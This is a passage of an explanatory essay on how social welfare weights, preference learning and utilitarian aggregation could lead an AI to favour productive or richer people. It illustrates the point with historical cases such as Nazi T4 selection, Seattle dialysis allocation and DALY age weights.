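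Giving everyone the same range also assumes that the distance between the best and worst outcomes is the same for everyone. A shared range would stop a super-beneficiary from claiming nearly all the resources, since its total could never exceed 1. But it would hide a real difference between someone who could be relieved of constant agony and someone with only minor discomforts at stake.

Harsanyi also argued for equal weights by asking what a rational person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone in society. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, an online post, quotes his claim that her preferences must follow the average of everyone's utilities "without any additional ethical postulates". In the three-person example, she would choose B, because its average is 11/3 and A's is 10/3. But the equal chance is itself an ethical assumption. If she had a one-in-two chance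 of being the first person and a one-in-four chance of being each of the others, she would expect 4 from A and 3.5 from B, and would choose A. An equal chance is a natural way to describe impartiality, but it would not persuade someone who already believes that engineers matter more.

### Weights that follow bargaining power

A designer who wants to avoid comparing people's utilities could let them bargain, or have the AI predict the bargain they would reach. Each of the two sides has an outside option, which is what it gets if the talks fail. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed picking the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options.

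Suppose two people can divide 100 units, and each gets nothing if they disagree. If the first person gets x units, the product of their gains is x × (100 − x), which is largest at x = 50, so they split the units equally. If she would have 40 units even without an agreement, the product becomes (x − 40) × (100 − x), which is largest at x = 70, so she gets 70 and the other person gets 30. Each gains 30 from the agreement, so the solution treats their gains equally but leaves her initial advantage in place.

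This method usefully prevents anyone from hiding a weight in the choice of units. Doubling one person's utility scale doubles the product for every possible agreement, so the best agreement stays the same. But the result depends on how well each person would do without an agreement. A surgeon whom other hospitals want to hire can hold out for more than a disabled man who depends on the agreement for his care, and an AI that imitated their bargain would preserve the surgeon's advantage.

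Nash's solution does not maximise a fixed weighted sum, and Peitler and Schlag note that no overall ranking that obeys expected utility theory can produce it in general. With suitable weights, though, a weighted sum can still give the same division in a particular case. If each person's welfare rises with the logarithm of their units, so that each extra unit adds less than the last, equal weights produce a 50/50 split and weights of 7 and 3 produce a 70/30 split. Some philosophers, notably David Gauthier, have nevertheless based morality on what rational people would agree to when bargaining.

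### Weights that follow wealth

Economists use models of the climate and the economy to estimate how much the world should spend on cutting emissions. These models usually assume that an extra dollar adds less welfare the richer its recipient is. In a model with several regions, weighting everyone's welfare equally would therefore favour moving money from rich regions to poor ones until their incomes were equal. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) explains how modellers prevent this with a method named after the economist Takashi Negishi.

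They first run the model with no weights and no trade or transfers between regions. For each period, they calculate how much welfare an extra dollar would add in each region, and set the region's weight to the inverse of that amount. They then rerun the model with these weights. Suppose welfare is the logarithm of consumption, and compare a person who consumes $50,000 a year with one who consumes $1,000. An extra dollar adds 50 times as much welfare for the poorer person, so the richer person's welfare gets 50 times the weight. The model then treats a dollar as equally valuable to both. It would not take $110 from the richer person to spare the poorer one a loss of $100, even though that loss is a tenth of her consumption.

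Kasy observes that utilitarians traditionally gave more weight to an extra euro for a poor person because it would add more welfare. Negishi weights cancel this effect by giving less weight to poor people's welfare, so that an extra euro counts equally for everyone.

Modellers use these weights partly because Negishi proved that maximising a suitably weighted sum reproduces the outcome of a competitive market, which makes that outcome easier to compute. The weights also keep the models from recommending huge transfers between countries, which modellers considered politically unrealistic. One group, quoted by Stanton, wrote that without the weights climate change "would be drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Another modeller described the weights as each region's "dollar voting rights". Stanton objects that the models are inconsistent, because they count a dollar as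 worth less to richer future generations but not to richer regions today. She also objects that modellers describe the weights in technical terms that hide what they mean for poor people.

A model can use equal weights without recommending transfers. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, forbids transfers in the climate model RICE and compares equal weights with Negishi weights. If the whole world must share one carbon price, equal weights raise the best price for 2025 by about 15%. If prices can differ between regions, equal weights raise them in rich countries and lower them in poor ones, and total emissions are 21% lower than with Negishi weights. Lang shows that equal weights could in principle lead to weaker climate policy, but here they lead to stronger policy, mainly because Africa, the poorest region, faces the greatest damage from additional emissions and has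 the fastest-growing population. The single price that would be best for Africa is more than twice the best one for the United States.

Cost-benefit analysis can favour the rich in a similar way when it adds up what people would pay for a policy. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, discusses a review of this method in criminal justice. Because richer people can pay more for safety, the method could recommend moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. The usual defence is that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but if nobody pays the compensation, the poor neighbourhood is left with fewer police.

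An AI that measured welfare by willingness to pay could favour productive people even if its designers had never mentioned productivity. People often earn more when employers value their work more highly, and people who earn more can pay more for what they want.

### Weights that follow accurate predictions

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider several people or countries that commission an AI together but disagree about the facts. A policy is Pareto-optimal for them if no other policy would be better for one party, by that party's own beliefs, without being worse for another. Critch and Russell find that such a policy generally cannot keep the parties' weights fixed.

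In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the cake's colour.

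To carry out this policy, the robot must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what the robot later observes. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice had given this a probability of 0.9 and Bob had given it 0.1, so her weight is now nine times his. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it in half scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20. If a second, independent observation favoured Alice by the same factor, the ratio would be 81 to 1. If Alice and Bob had agreed about the colour, their weights would have stayed equal, which is the case Harsanyi's theorem covers.

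The argument for such a policy is that both parties want it in advance. Critch and Russell hope that attractive terms would encourage countries to share a powerful AI rather than race to build their own. But they assume the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. Real parties might not understand what they were betting. If two provinces jointly commissioned a health ministry's AI and one had poor records of disease, that province's forecasts would tend to fail. Its patients could then lose priority for a reason unrelated to their needs.

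Someone could reject the Pareto principle in such cases. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that we should defer to people about their tastes but not about their factual beliefs. A designer who accepted this could keep the weights fixed and have the AI use the best available evidence for everyone. Alice and Bob would each get half the cake, though beforehand each would think they could do better.

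### How preference learning pools disagreement

To train a language model on raters' choices between answers, developers commonly fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score. A larger gap between two scores predicts that a larger share of raters will choose the higher-scoring answer. The reward model usually receives no information about who made each choice, so it fits one set of scores to people who disagree.

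*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that this procedure in effect combines raters' preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every other option a voter ranks below it. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, and 40 rank them Y, Z, X. X gets 120 points, Y gets 60 + 80 = 140, and Z gets 40. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the reward model gives Y the highest score, even though 60% of raters prefer X to Y. Without Z, X would have come first. Whoever chooses the answers that raters compare can therefore change which answer wins, even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

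The scores may also fail to reflect how much an answer matters to each person. The same paper describes a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of the students giving feedback come from richer families and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This slightly helps the majority but can do serious harm to students who need the grant. In an invented example, if 90 students each gain 1 unit from leaving the grant out and 10 each lose 50, the total gain is 90 units and the total loss is 500, yet 90% of the students would choose to leave it out. The paper proposes estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that developers can use a wide range as a sign of hidden disagreement.

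*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how far this kind of training can fall short of maximising average utility. It assumes that raters choose more consistently when they care more about the difference between two answers. A student who barely minds might choose either way, so the choices give some information about strength of feeling. But once a student nearly always makes the same choice, caring ten times as much hardly changes the data. The paper compares the highest average utility any policy could achieve with what each training method achieves in the worst case. Standard methods can do far worse than the best policy, and depending on which pairs raters see, the shortfall may have no limit. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that raters would not reject on average in favour of any other, has the best worst-case guarantee possible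 from such comparisons.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) connects this method to a voting rule that chooses an option with certainty if it beats every other option by a majority. In the example with three answers, X beats both Y and Z by 60 to 40, so the rule chooses X whether or not Z is available. Whoever decides whether to include Z can therefore no longer change the result. But the 40 raters who put X last always get X, even if it harms them far more than it helps the other 60.

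## Would maximising total welfare favour productive people?

An AI that maximised total welfare would treat people differently even if it gave everyone a weight of 1 and measured their welfare on a common scale. It would respond to differences in how much people produce, how much they gain from the same resources and how many others depend on them. If it could assign both work and income, it would tend to leave the most productive people worse off than everyone else. But if it had only one dose of a life-saving drug, it might give the dose to one of those people, because others live partly off what that person produces.

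### People who produce more

The economist James Mirrlees describes a simple case in his chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams. Tom and Dick have the same tastes, but an hour of Tom's work produces twice as much as an hour of Dick's. The more either man consumes, the less he gains from consuming a little more, and the longer he works, the more he minds working a little longer. A planner decides how much each man works and how to share what they produce.

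Suppose each person's welfare is ln(c) − l²/2, where c is how much he consumes, l is how much he works and ln is the natural logarithm. Tom produces 2 units of goods per unit of work, and Dick produces 1. Consuming slightly more raises a person's welfare at the rate 1/c, so whoever has less gains more from extra goods, and a planner maximising total welfare gives both the same amount. Working slightly more lowers a person's welfare at the rate l. Tom needs only half a unit of work to make a unit of goods, so producing slightly more lowers his welfare at the rate l/2 and Dick's at the rate l, where l is each man's own amount of work. To produce the goods with the least loss of welfare, the planner makes these two rates equal, so Tom works twice as much as Dick.

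Together they must produce what they consume, so each gets 1.58 units of goods. Tom does 1.26 units of work and Dick does 0.63. Tom's welfare is −0.34 and Dick's is 0.26. (Zero is the welfare of someone who consumes one unit and does no work, so a negative number does not mean that a life is not worth living.) Tom makes four-fifths of the goods and consumes half of them. Without a planner, each would do one unit of work and keep what he made, and Tom would be better off than Dick, with welfare of 0.19 compared with −0.50.

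In Mirrlees's own, more general version, Tom also ends up with less income than Dick. This can happen if people enjoy money more when they have free time, because Dick has more free time. Mirrlees compares the result to the principle "From each according to his ability, to each according to his need". He does not see its strangeness as an objection, since he had no earlier moral intuition about the problem and thinks a valuable moral theory should sometimes surprise people.

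Tom has a good reason to hide his ability. If he convinced the planner that he was as slow as Dick, he could do 0.32 units of work, consume 1.58 units of goods and reach a welfare of 0.41, at least until the goods ran out. The planner could remove the temptation by promising never to leave him worse off than Dick, and Mirrlees thinks this is how utilitarianism is most likely to end up recommending equality. If the planner sees only what each person chooses to produce, it has to let Tom keep enough to make the extra work worthwhile. *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* identifies this restriction, that people choose how much to work, as the one that makes income tax a "second best" problem. These are the best results the planner can achieve with the same welfare formula:

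| What the planner can do | Tom's welfare | Dick's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so each keeps what he makes | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.31 |
| Assign work and consumption, knowing that Tom is more productive | −0.34 | 0.26 | −0.08 |
| The same, without leaving Tom worse off than Dick | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.13 |
| Set consumption only by what each chooses to produce | 0.01 | −0.19 | −0.18 |

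Total welfare is highest when the planner can identify productive people like Tom and make them work, which is also when Tom is worst off. An AI that could infer people's abilities from their school and employment records would come closer to identifying them than any tax office has. It would still need the power to keep Tom working, since he could emigrate or stop making an effort.

### People who gain more from the same resources

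Tom and Dick get the same benefit from the same goods, but *Freer than others*, in the London Review of Books, points out that people with equal resources often differ in what they can do with them.

Suppose a planner has 100 units to share between Ann, whose welfare is 2√c, and Ben, whose welfare is √c. Neither of them produces anything. An extra unit adds welfare at the rate 1/√c for Ann and at half that rate for Ben, so the two rates are equal when Ann has four times as much as Ben. The planner therefore gives Ann 80 units and Ben 20. Compared with equal shares, this raises Ann's welfare from 14.1 to 17.9, lowers Ben's from 7.1 to 4.5 and raises the total by about 5%. (A rule that equalised their welfare would do the reverse and give Ben the 80.)

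The size of the gap depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. If Ann's welfare were 2 ln(c) and Ben's were ln(c), she would get 67 units. If c^0.9 replaced the square root, so that welfare rose almost in proportion to resources, she would get 99.9. Even with the square root, a super-beneficiary with a welfare of 10√c would get 99 units.

*Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) made this problem famous with the example of a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. Maximising total utility gives the pleasure-wizard more income. The disabled person is worse off in two ways, because he gets less utility from each pound and also has fewer pounds.

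Sen does not claim maximising the total always gives disabled people less, because someone can have a harder life and still gain more from an extra pound. Suppose Ann's welfare from c units is √c, while Ben's is √(c − 20) because he must spend his first 20 units on a wheelchair. The planner now gives Ben 60 units and Ann 40, and they end up equally well off. So maximising the total compensates Ben for a disability that adds a fixed cost, but penalises him for one that halves what he gains from every unit.

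Anyone who thinks that being worse off gives a person even some extra claim has already rejected the simple total, so Sen's objection does not require giving the worse-off person priority every time. Mirrlees, who defends the total, replies that he would set aside few resources for himself if he were conscious for only a minute a day. In Sen's view, utilitarianism produces equality only when everyone happens to get the same utility from the same income.

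### Edgeworth's ranking of classes and sexes

A century before Sen's lecture, Francis Ysidro Edgeworth also concluded, in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), that maximising happiness meant giving more to people who gain more from what they receive, and he approved of this. He reprinted the essay in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), an early classic of mathematical economics. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), he wanted to turn utilitarianism into an exact science built on evolutionary biology and psychophysics, the measurement of sensation.

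Edgeworth defined one person as having a greater capacity for happiness than another if he gets more pleasure from any given amount of wealth and from any given increase in it. He imagined bringing everyone up to the zero point of happiness and then handing out the remaining wealth in small portions. The first portion goes to someone with the highest capacity, and the next to another person with the same capacity. People with a slightly lower capacity receive nothing until those with the highest capacity have so much that a further portion would give more pleasure to someone with the lower capacity. He allowed that shares should become equal in a famine, on the assumption that having nothing is infinitely painful.

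Edgeworth divided work in the same way. He thought the people most capable of work should do so much more of it that they suffer more fatigue than everyone else, as Tom does. But he also assumed that capacity for work and capacity for pleasure generally go together, and this changes who ends up better off. If Tom gets twice as much welfare from consumption as Dick, so that his welfare is 2 ln(c) − l²/2, the planner gives Tom 2.58 units of goods and Dick 1.29. Tom still does twice as much work as Dick, but his welfare is now 0.70 and Dick's is −0.04.

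Edgeworth believed that both capacities rose with evolution and that "civilised" people, the upper classes, the talented and men had more of them. He thought this gave a utilitarian basis for the privileges of rank and for higher pay for skilled work, even when the work was more pleasant. He also thought that women's supposedly lower capacity for happiness justified their "disabilities", though their finer sense of beauty entitled them to certain luxuries and their weakness excused them from the hardest work. He favoured giving extra votes to people with a greater capacity for happiness, and thought education should go mainly to the most advanced because they would improve most.

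Edgeworth then argued that everyone above a certain level of capacity should have as many children as possible and everyone below it should have none. He suggested that the excluded classes might find comfort in celibate monasteries, an idea he took from Francis Galton, or might emigrate. He also accepted that society might make some poorer people less happy to make the upper classes happier, but not to the point of starvation, which he thought the pleasures of the rich could not outweigh.

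Edgeworth gave every unit of pleasure the same weight, whoever felt it. His mathematics shows only that people with a greater capacity for happiness should get more. His ranking of classes and sexes came from his beliefs about who those people were, for which he had weak evidence. He cited other writers' opinions that more evolved beings feel more pleasure, and reasoned that people who enjoy the "higher pleasures" must be more capable of happiness. He admitted that some applications depended on "supposed, rather than ascertained" differences, and said that nobody should sacrifice the present to the future without the highest scientific certainty.

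Edgeworth's argument is also circular. He treated the match between his conclusions and existing customs as support for utilitarianism, but he got that match by assuming the differences in capacity that people already used to justify those customs. An AI could make a similar mistake with medical records. If one group has always had better follow-up care, its members will have gained more from each operation, and the AI may treat this as a greater capacity to benefit from surgery and give them more operations.

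### When nobody knows who gains more

Edgeworth thought people could already tell roughly who had the greater capacity for happiness. In *The Economics of Control* (1944), the economist Abba Lerner argued that if we cannot tell, maximising total satisfaction favours equal incomes. *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"* (1945) explains that Lerner began from the familiar principle that total satisfaction is highest when an extra pound would add the same satisfaction for everyone. He then considered what to do if nobody knows how much it would add for each person.

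Suppose the planner knows that one of two people has a welfare of 2√c and the other √c, but not which. Splitting the 100 units equally gives a total welfare of 21.2. If the planner instead gives 80 units to one person at random, a correct guess raises the total to 22.4, while a wrong guess lowers it to 17.9 because the person who gains more from each unit gets only 20. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the loss from guessing wrong is almost three times the gain from guessing right, so the best choice is an equal split.

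In *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, Friedman (1947) found the conclusion interesting but thought the appeal to ignorance made the argument loose. He replaced it with the assumption that income is statistically independent of people's capacity to enjoy it. If everyone is sorted into classes of people who get the same satisfaction from the same income, equal incomes within each class produce the highest total. Under the independence assumption, average income is the same in every class, so everyone has the same income, and the planner never has to find out who belongs to which class.

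Friedman lists four other assumptions behind the result: different people's satisfactions can be meaningfully compared and added, each person cares only about his own income, extra income adds less satisfaction the more a person has, and total income does not depend on how it is divided. Lerner knew that the last was false, since people work less if they keep less, and he accepted the need for a compromise between equality and incentives. Friedman suggested that training people or taxing inheritances might reduce inequality with less damage to production than redistributing income directly.

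According to *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (2007), Lerner's most controversial assumption is that every way of matching people to levels of enjoyment is equally likely. The assumption fails if the planner has even a weak belief about who gains more. If the planner thinks there is a 60% chance that the first person is the one with 2√c, it expects his welfare to be (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1)√c = 1.6√c and the other person's to be 1.4√c. The best shares are proportional to the squares of these numbers, 2.56 and 1.96, so the split is about 57/43. At 90% the split is 75/25, and at certainty it returns to 80/20.

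An objective that weights everyone equally can still favour one group over another if the AI believes the groups differ. Suppose a health ministry's AI believes that 60% of the people in one town and 40% of those in another gain twice as much from treatment as everyone else, but it cannot tell which individuals these are. For every 100 units it divides between one resident of each town, it gives 57 to the first and 43 to the second. Residents of the second town who would gain twice as much also get only 43, because of where they live.

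The AI would do this for very little benefit. Compared with equal shares, the 57/43 split raises expected total welfare by about 0.2% if the AI's belief is true, and lowers it by about 0.2% if the belief is false and the towns do not differ. An official who checked only total welfare would hardly notice the mistake, although people in the second town would get almost a quarter less than people in the first.

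More accurate predictions about individuals would help the residents whom the AI had misjudged because of their town, but would not restore equal division. A system that could measure how much each person gains would give 80 units to one and 20 to the other, as Edgeworth wanted, and Lerner's argument for equal shares would no longer apply.

### People whose survival benefits others

So far the planner has divided goods among people who will be alive in any case. When it has to choose whom to save, a productive person has an advantage. Suppose Tom and Dick both need a drug and the planner has only one dose. Jane, who is healthy and as productive as Dick, will live with whoever survives. If the planner saves Dick, he and Jane each end up with a welfare of −0.50. If it saves Tom, he ends up with −0.34 and Jane with 0.26. Saving Tom raises the total by 0.92, and more than four-fifths of that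 is Jane's gain. The planner therefore saves Tom mainly because doing so benefits Jane, who ends up better off than he does.

Mirrlees gives a starker example. Two castaways in a boat with one oar may be wise to give most of the food to the one who rows, because keeping him rowing benefits them both. Unlike Tom, the rower does better than the other castaway even though the planner knows exactly what each can do, because he needs the extra food to row.

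Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) applies reasoning about indirect benefits to whole countries. He argues that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, which makes the expected value of the future enormous. Some things people do now could influence that future, so the effect on humanity's long-term path matters most from a global perspective.

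Saving someone's life benefits that person directly and also has what Beckstead calls ripple effects on everyone else and on later generations. He suggests that these effects may be much larger in rich countries, which produce more innovation and have more productive workers. He therefore finds it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. The difference comes from the expected effects on others, most of whom have not yet been born, since the people in the two countries have the same weight and may have as much to gain.

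Beckstead limits this claim. By "important" he means only that something has good consequences for the world, leaving aside other moral considerations. He does not try to settle who is responsible for helping, how much the present generation should sacrifice, or how the far future compares with justice and special obligations. He also says that his wider argument needs a lot of empirical information. The passage therefore makes a conditional claim about consequences and does not recommend moving aid from poor countries to rich ones.

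Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism (the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority), takes the passage to imply that longtermists should give to the rich rather than to people in extreme poverty, which Torres argues would reinforce racial subordination. Other critics want strong norms against any argument that could justify transferring resources from the worst-off people to the best-off.

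Defenders reply that longtermism does not commit anyone to giving money to people who are already rich. They also point out that saving a life costs far more in a rich country. If, for illustration, it costs $5,000 in a poor country and $500,000 in a rich one, then $500,000 could save 100 people in the poor country or one in the rich country. For the rich country to be the better choice, saving one person there would have to do more than 100 times as much good as saving one person in the poor country. That is a large difference to attribute to ripple effects, though an argument that gives great weight to trillions of future people does not rule it out.

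The reply about cost works only while it costs more to help some people than others. A hospital with two patients and one ventilator pays the same whichever patient it treats, so the condition "other things being equal" may nearly hold. An AI that followed Beckstead's reasoning could then prefer the patient with the more productive job or from the more productive country. Critics who worry about the principle rather than present aid budgets therefore have a point that the defenders' figures do not rebut.

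Another defence is that the argument favours people for their innovation, not their race. Someone who applied it 800 years ago might have favoured the Islamic world, which was then far ahead in science and had engineers such as Ismail al-Jazari. But the person who offers this defence admits that the Mongol invasions soon destroyed much of what those ripple effects would have built on. The example shows that the argument has no built-in preference for Europeans, but also that such forecasts can fail badly.

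The size of a ripple effect also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a colleague would have made an engineer's invention ten years later, saving the engineer's life adds ten years of the invention's benefits and may leave the following million years unchanged. A country's average output per worker measures neither this difference nor the harm that productive people can do, for example by inventing a weapon.

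### What would have to be true

A welfare maximiser has reason to favour a group for its conversion efficiency only if it has evidence that members would gain more welfare than others from the next unit of resources, given what they already have. Evidence that they are happier or recover better on average is not enough. If Ann had 90 units and Ben had 10, the maximiser would take 10 units from Ann, even though she gets twice as much welfare from any given amount.

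Actual incomes are often much more unequal than that. The two people in the Negishi example consume $50,000 and $1,000 a year. With logarithmic welfare, the richer one would have to be 50 times as good at converting money into welfare before the next dollar should go to him. With square-root welfare, he would have to be about 7 times as good. Unless people differ that much, a planner with equal weights would send most of its extra money to the poor, even without valuing equality for its own sake.

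Diminishing returns protect people less in a hospital than in a tax system. Doctors cannot divide a heart between patients, and a patient who has had little care may still gain less from an operation than a healthier one.

It is also hard to find out how much anyone gains from money. Mirrlees imagines Tom and Dick discussing this. Tom suggests that Dick gains 20% more than he does, while Dick thinks 10% is ample. If welfare rises with the square root of money, maximising their total welfare would give Dick 59 of 100 units on Tom's estimate and 55 on his own. A third man, Harry, insists that nobody is better off with more than £5,000 a year, and the other two cannot prove him wrong. Mirrlees assumes that all three are sincere, but if they knew that an AI would divide money according to their answers, each would have a reason to exaggerate.

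Observing people's choices would not settle the question, because the same choices fit more than one scale of welfare. Suppose the planner doubled Tom's welfare scale because his wage is twice Dick's. Tom would make the same choices as before, but total welfare would now be highest if each man did one unit of work and kept what he made, as they did without a planner. Scaling welfare by wages removes the whole case for redistribution in this example, as Negishi weights do in climate models.

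Using income as the measure of welfare would go further. If the ministry's AI did this, treating a retired woman's arthritis would add nothing to the total unless it changed somebody's pay, however much pain it relieved. Giving her a weight of 1 would not help, because her gain would count as zero. Valuing lives by lost earnings has the same effect. If the planner maximised output instead, it would also ignore fatigue and make both Tom and Dick work as much as they physically could.

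Manski warns that economists sometimes choose a welfare function because it is easy to analyse or because it justifies a policy they already favour. Income is a convenient measure because governments record it and a computer can add it up, but it can be a poor guide even to how long people live. An essay about Sen in The New York Review of Books reports that Costa Ricans lived as long as Americans on a twelfth of the national income per head, though its figures are now decades old.

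## When have institutions ranked people by their productivity?

Institutions have used people's work, income or job prospects to decide whom to help. Some were trying to improve welfare generally, and their mistakes best show how a welfare maximiser might go wrong. Others had a narrower aim, and the Nazi state killed people whose welfare it did not count at all.

The idea that a group's right to exist depends on its contribution is older than any of these cases. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) describes how European writers ranked peoples by mental ability to justify conquering them. Some even excused the extermination of "primitive peoples" on the grounds that, in the words of the Victorian cleric Frederic Farrar, they had not "added one iota" to the world's knowledge, arts or manufactures.

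### Killing people who could not work

In 1920 the German jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published the tract *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Life*. Binding argued that some lives had lost all value, both to the people living them and to society, and that the law should allow doctors to end them. But he insisted that the law respect even the sickest person's will to live. Hoche was more concerned with cost. He called people in long-term institutional care "ballast existences", estimated what each cost per year, and compared Germany after the First World War to a difficult expedition that had no room for weak members.

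In autumn 1939 Hitler authorised the killing of psychiatric patients. Officials organised it from Tiergartenstraße 4 in Berlin, the address that gave the "T4" programme its name. The Interior Ministry sent institutions forms for reporting patients, with spaces for diagnosis, length of stay, "race", visits from relatives and an exact description of the patient's work. Model answers in the instructions included "field work, does not do much" and "locksmith's shop, good skilled worker". Institutions had to report patients with certain diagnoses who could do no work or only simple mechanical tasks. They also had to report anyone who had been there for at least five years, "criminally insane" patients, and those who lacked German citizenship or "German or related blood". Three doctors who had usually never met the patient marked the form with a plus for death or a minus for life, and a senior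 doctor made the final decision.

Staff at six killing centres gassed about 70,000 people between January 1940 and August 1941. A statistical report found after the war at Hartheim, one of the centres, gives the number as 70,273. Assuming the victims would otherwise have lived another ten years, the report calculates that their deaths had saved food worth about 142 million Reichsmarks, or roughly 2,000 per person.

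About 30,000 of the victims' medical files survived and were found in Berlin in the early 1990s. Gerrit Hohendorf, Maike Rotzoll and colleagues compared a sample of about 3,000 with the files of patients who had escaped selection. A patient's recorded ability to work was the most important difference between the two groups. Whether doctors considered the illness hereditary seemed to matter much less, although the Nazis had long used heredity to justify their policies towards disabled people. Productivity was not the only criterion, however, because from 1940 the organisers had Jewish patients killed regardless of their diagnosis or ability to work.

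The ministry did not tell the institutions what the forms were for. Some directors guessed that the government wanted to take their best workers for the war effort, so they tried to keep these patients by understating how well they worked, which made the patients more likely to die.

In August 1941 the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens August von Galen, condemned the killings in a sermon. He warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, it could kill anyone who became old or infirm, including soldiers who came home disabled. Hitler halted the gassings later that month. Historians disagree about how far protests caused this, since the organisers had already reached their original target of about 70,000. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients by starvation and overdose until 1945. Estimates of the total killed across Germany and occupied Europe range from 200,000 to 300,000.

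T4 shows what a productivity criterion can be used to justify when officials treat people's lives only as a cost. It does not show what maximising welfare implies, because the Hartheim calculation counted only the food, while any welfare function that included the victims would have counted the years they lost and their families' grief.

### Choosing patients for dialysis

The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in 1962 with a treatment that could keep people with kidney failure alive indefinitely, but it had only a few places. Doctors first ruled out medically unsuitable candidates. A committee of seven volunteers then chose among the rest. Its members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon.

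The committee aimed to choose fairly among people who would otherwise die, but nobody had given it a rule. In *They Decide Who Lives, Who Dies*, a 1962 report for *Life* magazine, Shana Alexander wrote that the members considered a candidate's age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, wealth, education, occupation and future potential. In one discussion, a member looking for the greatest potential service to society favoured a chemist and an accountant because of their education. Another was impressed that a small businessman was active in his church. The members also restricted treatment to residents of Washington State, whose taxes had helped to pay for the research.

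Some of this information would matter to a welfare maximiser, such as the number of dependants, because a parent's death also harms the children. The committee valued churchgoing as a sign of good character, which is closer to giving the patient's own welfare more weight. The members had no common scale for comparing dependants with character, and they could easily assume that people like themselves were more valuable to society. In a 1968 article in the *UCLA Law Review*, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused the committee of judging people by middle-class standards, and suggested that a nonconformist like Henry David Thoreau would have fared badly if he had needed treatment there.

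The committee was most likely to refuse dialysis to people without steady jobs, families or conventional habits. Critics discredited its criteria, but the need to choose between patients faded as dialysis became more widely available, and public money removed it after Congress extended Medicare, the public health insurance programme, to nearly all Americans with kidney failure in 1972.

### Pricing lives by income

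The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for the world's governments. In its 1995 report, a chapter led by the economist David Pearce summarised estimates of the total harm that climate change would do. Some estimates valued a death in a rich country at about $1.5 million and a death in a poor country at about $150,000.

The figures came from what people would pay to reduce a small risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $150 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $1.5 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. If people with a tenth of the income would each pay $15, the value is $150,000. The chapter's defenders said these numbers measured willingness to pay for safety and did not rank anyone's worth. But once analysts add the numbers together, a policy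 that prevents one death in a rich country scores as well as one that prevents ten in a poor country.

The campaigner Aubrey Meyer and his Global Commons Institute led the opposition, and India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, called for the figures to be removed. Pearce and his co-authors refused to change the chapter, so it was published with the figures. The governments approved a summary that did not endorse them and stated that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

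As with Negishi weights, the bias against poor people came from adding dollars rather than welfare. If welfare is the logarithm of income, converting the payments into welfare before adding them would give both deaths the same value. Samuel Fankhauser, Richard Tol and Pearce discussed this kind of adjustment in a 1997 paper, *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages*.

### Counting the years of working age for more

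The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures the burden of disease by adding years lost to early death and years lived with illness or disability, with the latter marked down according to severity. The World Bank used it in 1993 to help governments decide which health programmes would do the most good. In the original version, a year of healthy life counted for more at some ages than at others. The weight at age x was

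0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

Under this weighting, the value of a year peaks at 1.52 at age 25. A year is worth 0.31 at age 2 and 0.71 at age 70, and more than 1 only between the ages of about 9 and 55. A programme that gave 100 extra years of health to 25-year-olds would score more than twice as much as one that gave 100 extra years to 70-year-olds.

Christopher Murray, who developed the measure, denied that these weights valued people by their economic output. In a 1994 paper he argued that young children and old people depend on other adults for physical, emotional and financial support, so illness among those adults harms more people. He also refused to let the weights vary with income or education.

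Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson replied in *Disability-adjusted life years: a critical review* (1997) that the age weights still depended partly on people's usefulness to others. If usefulness justified favouring 25-year-olds, it would seem also to justify favouring a doctor over an unemployed person of the same age. Murray could answer that the weights do not permanently favour any group, because everyone who lives a full life passes through all the ages, but this does not apply to a child who dies at two.

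The Global Burden of Disease study dropped age weights in its 2010 edition, published in 2012, and has since counted a year of healthy life equally at every age. Its measure of lost health no longer includes a judgement about how much other people need a person to be healthy.

### Sorting job seekers in Austria

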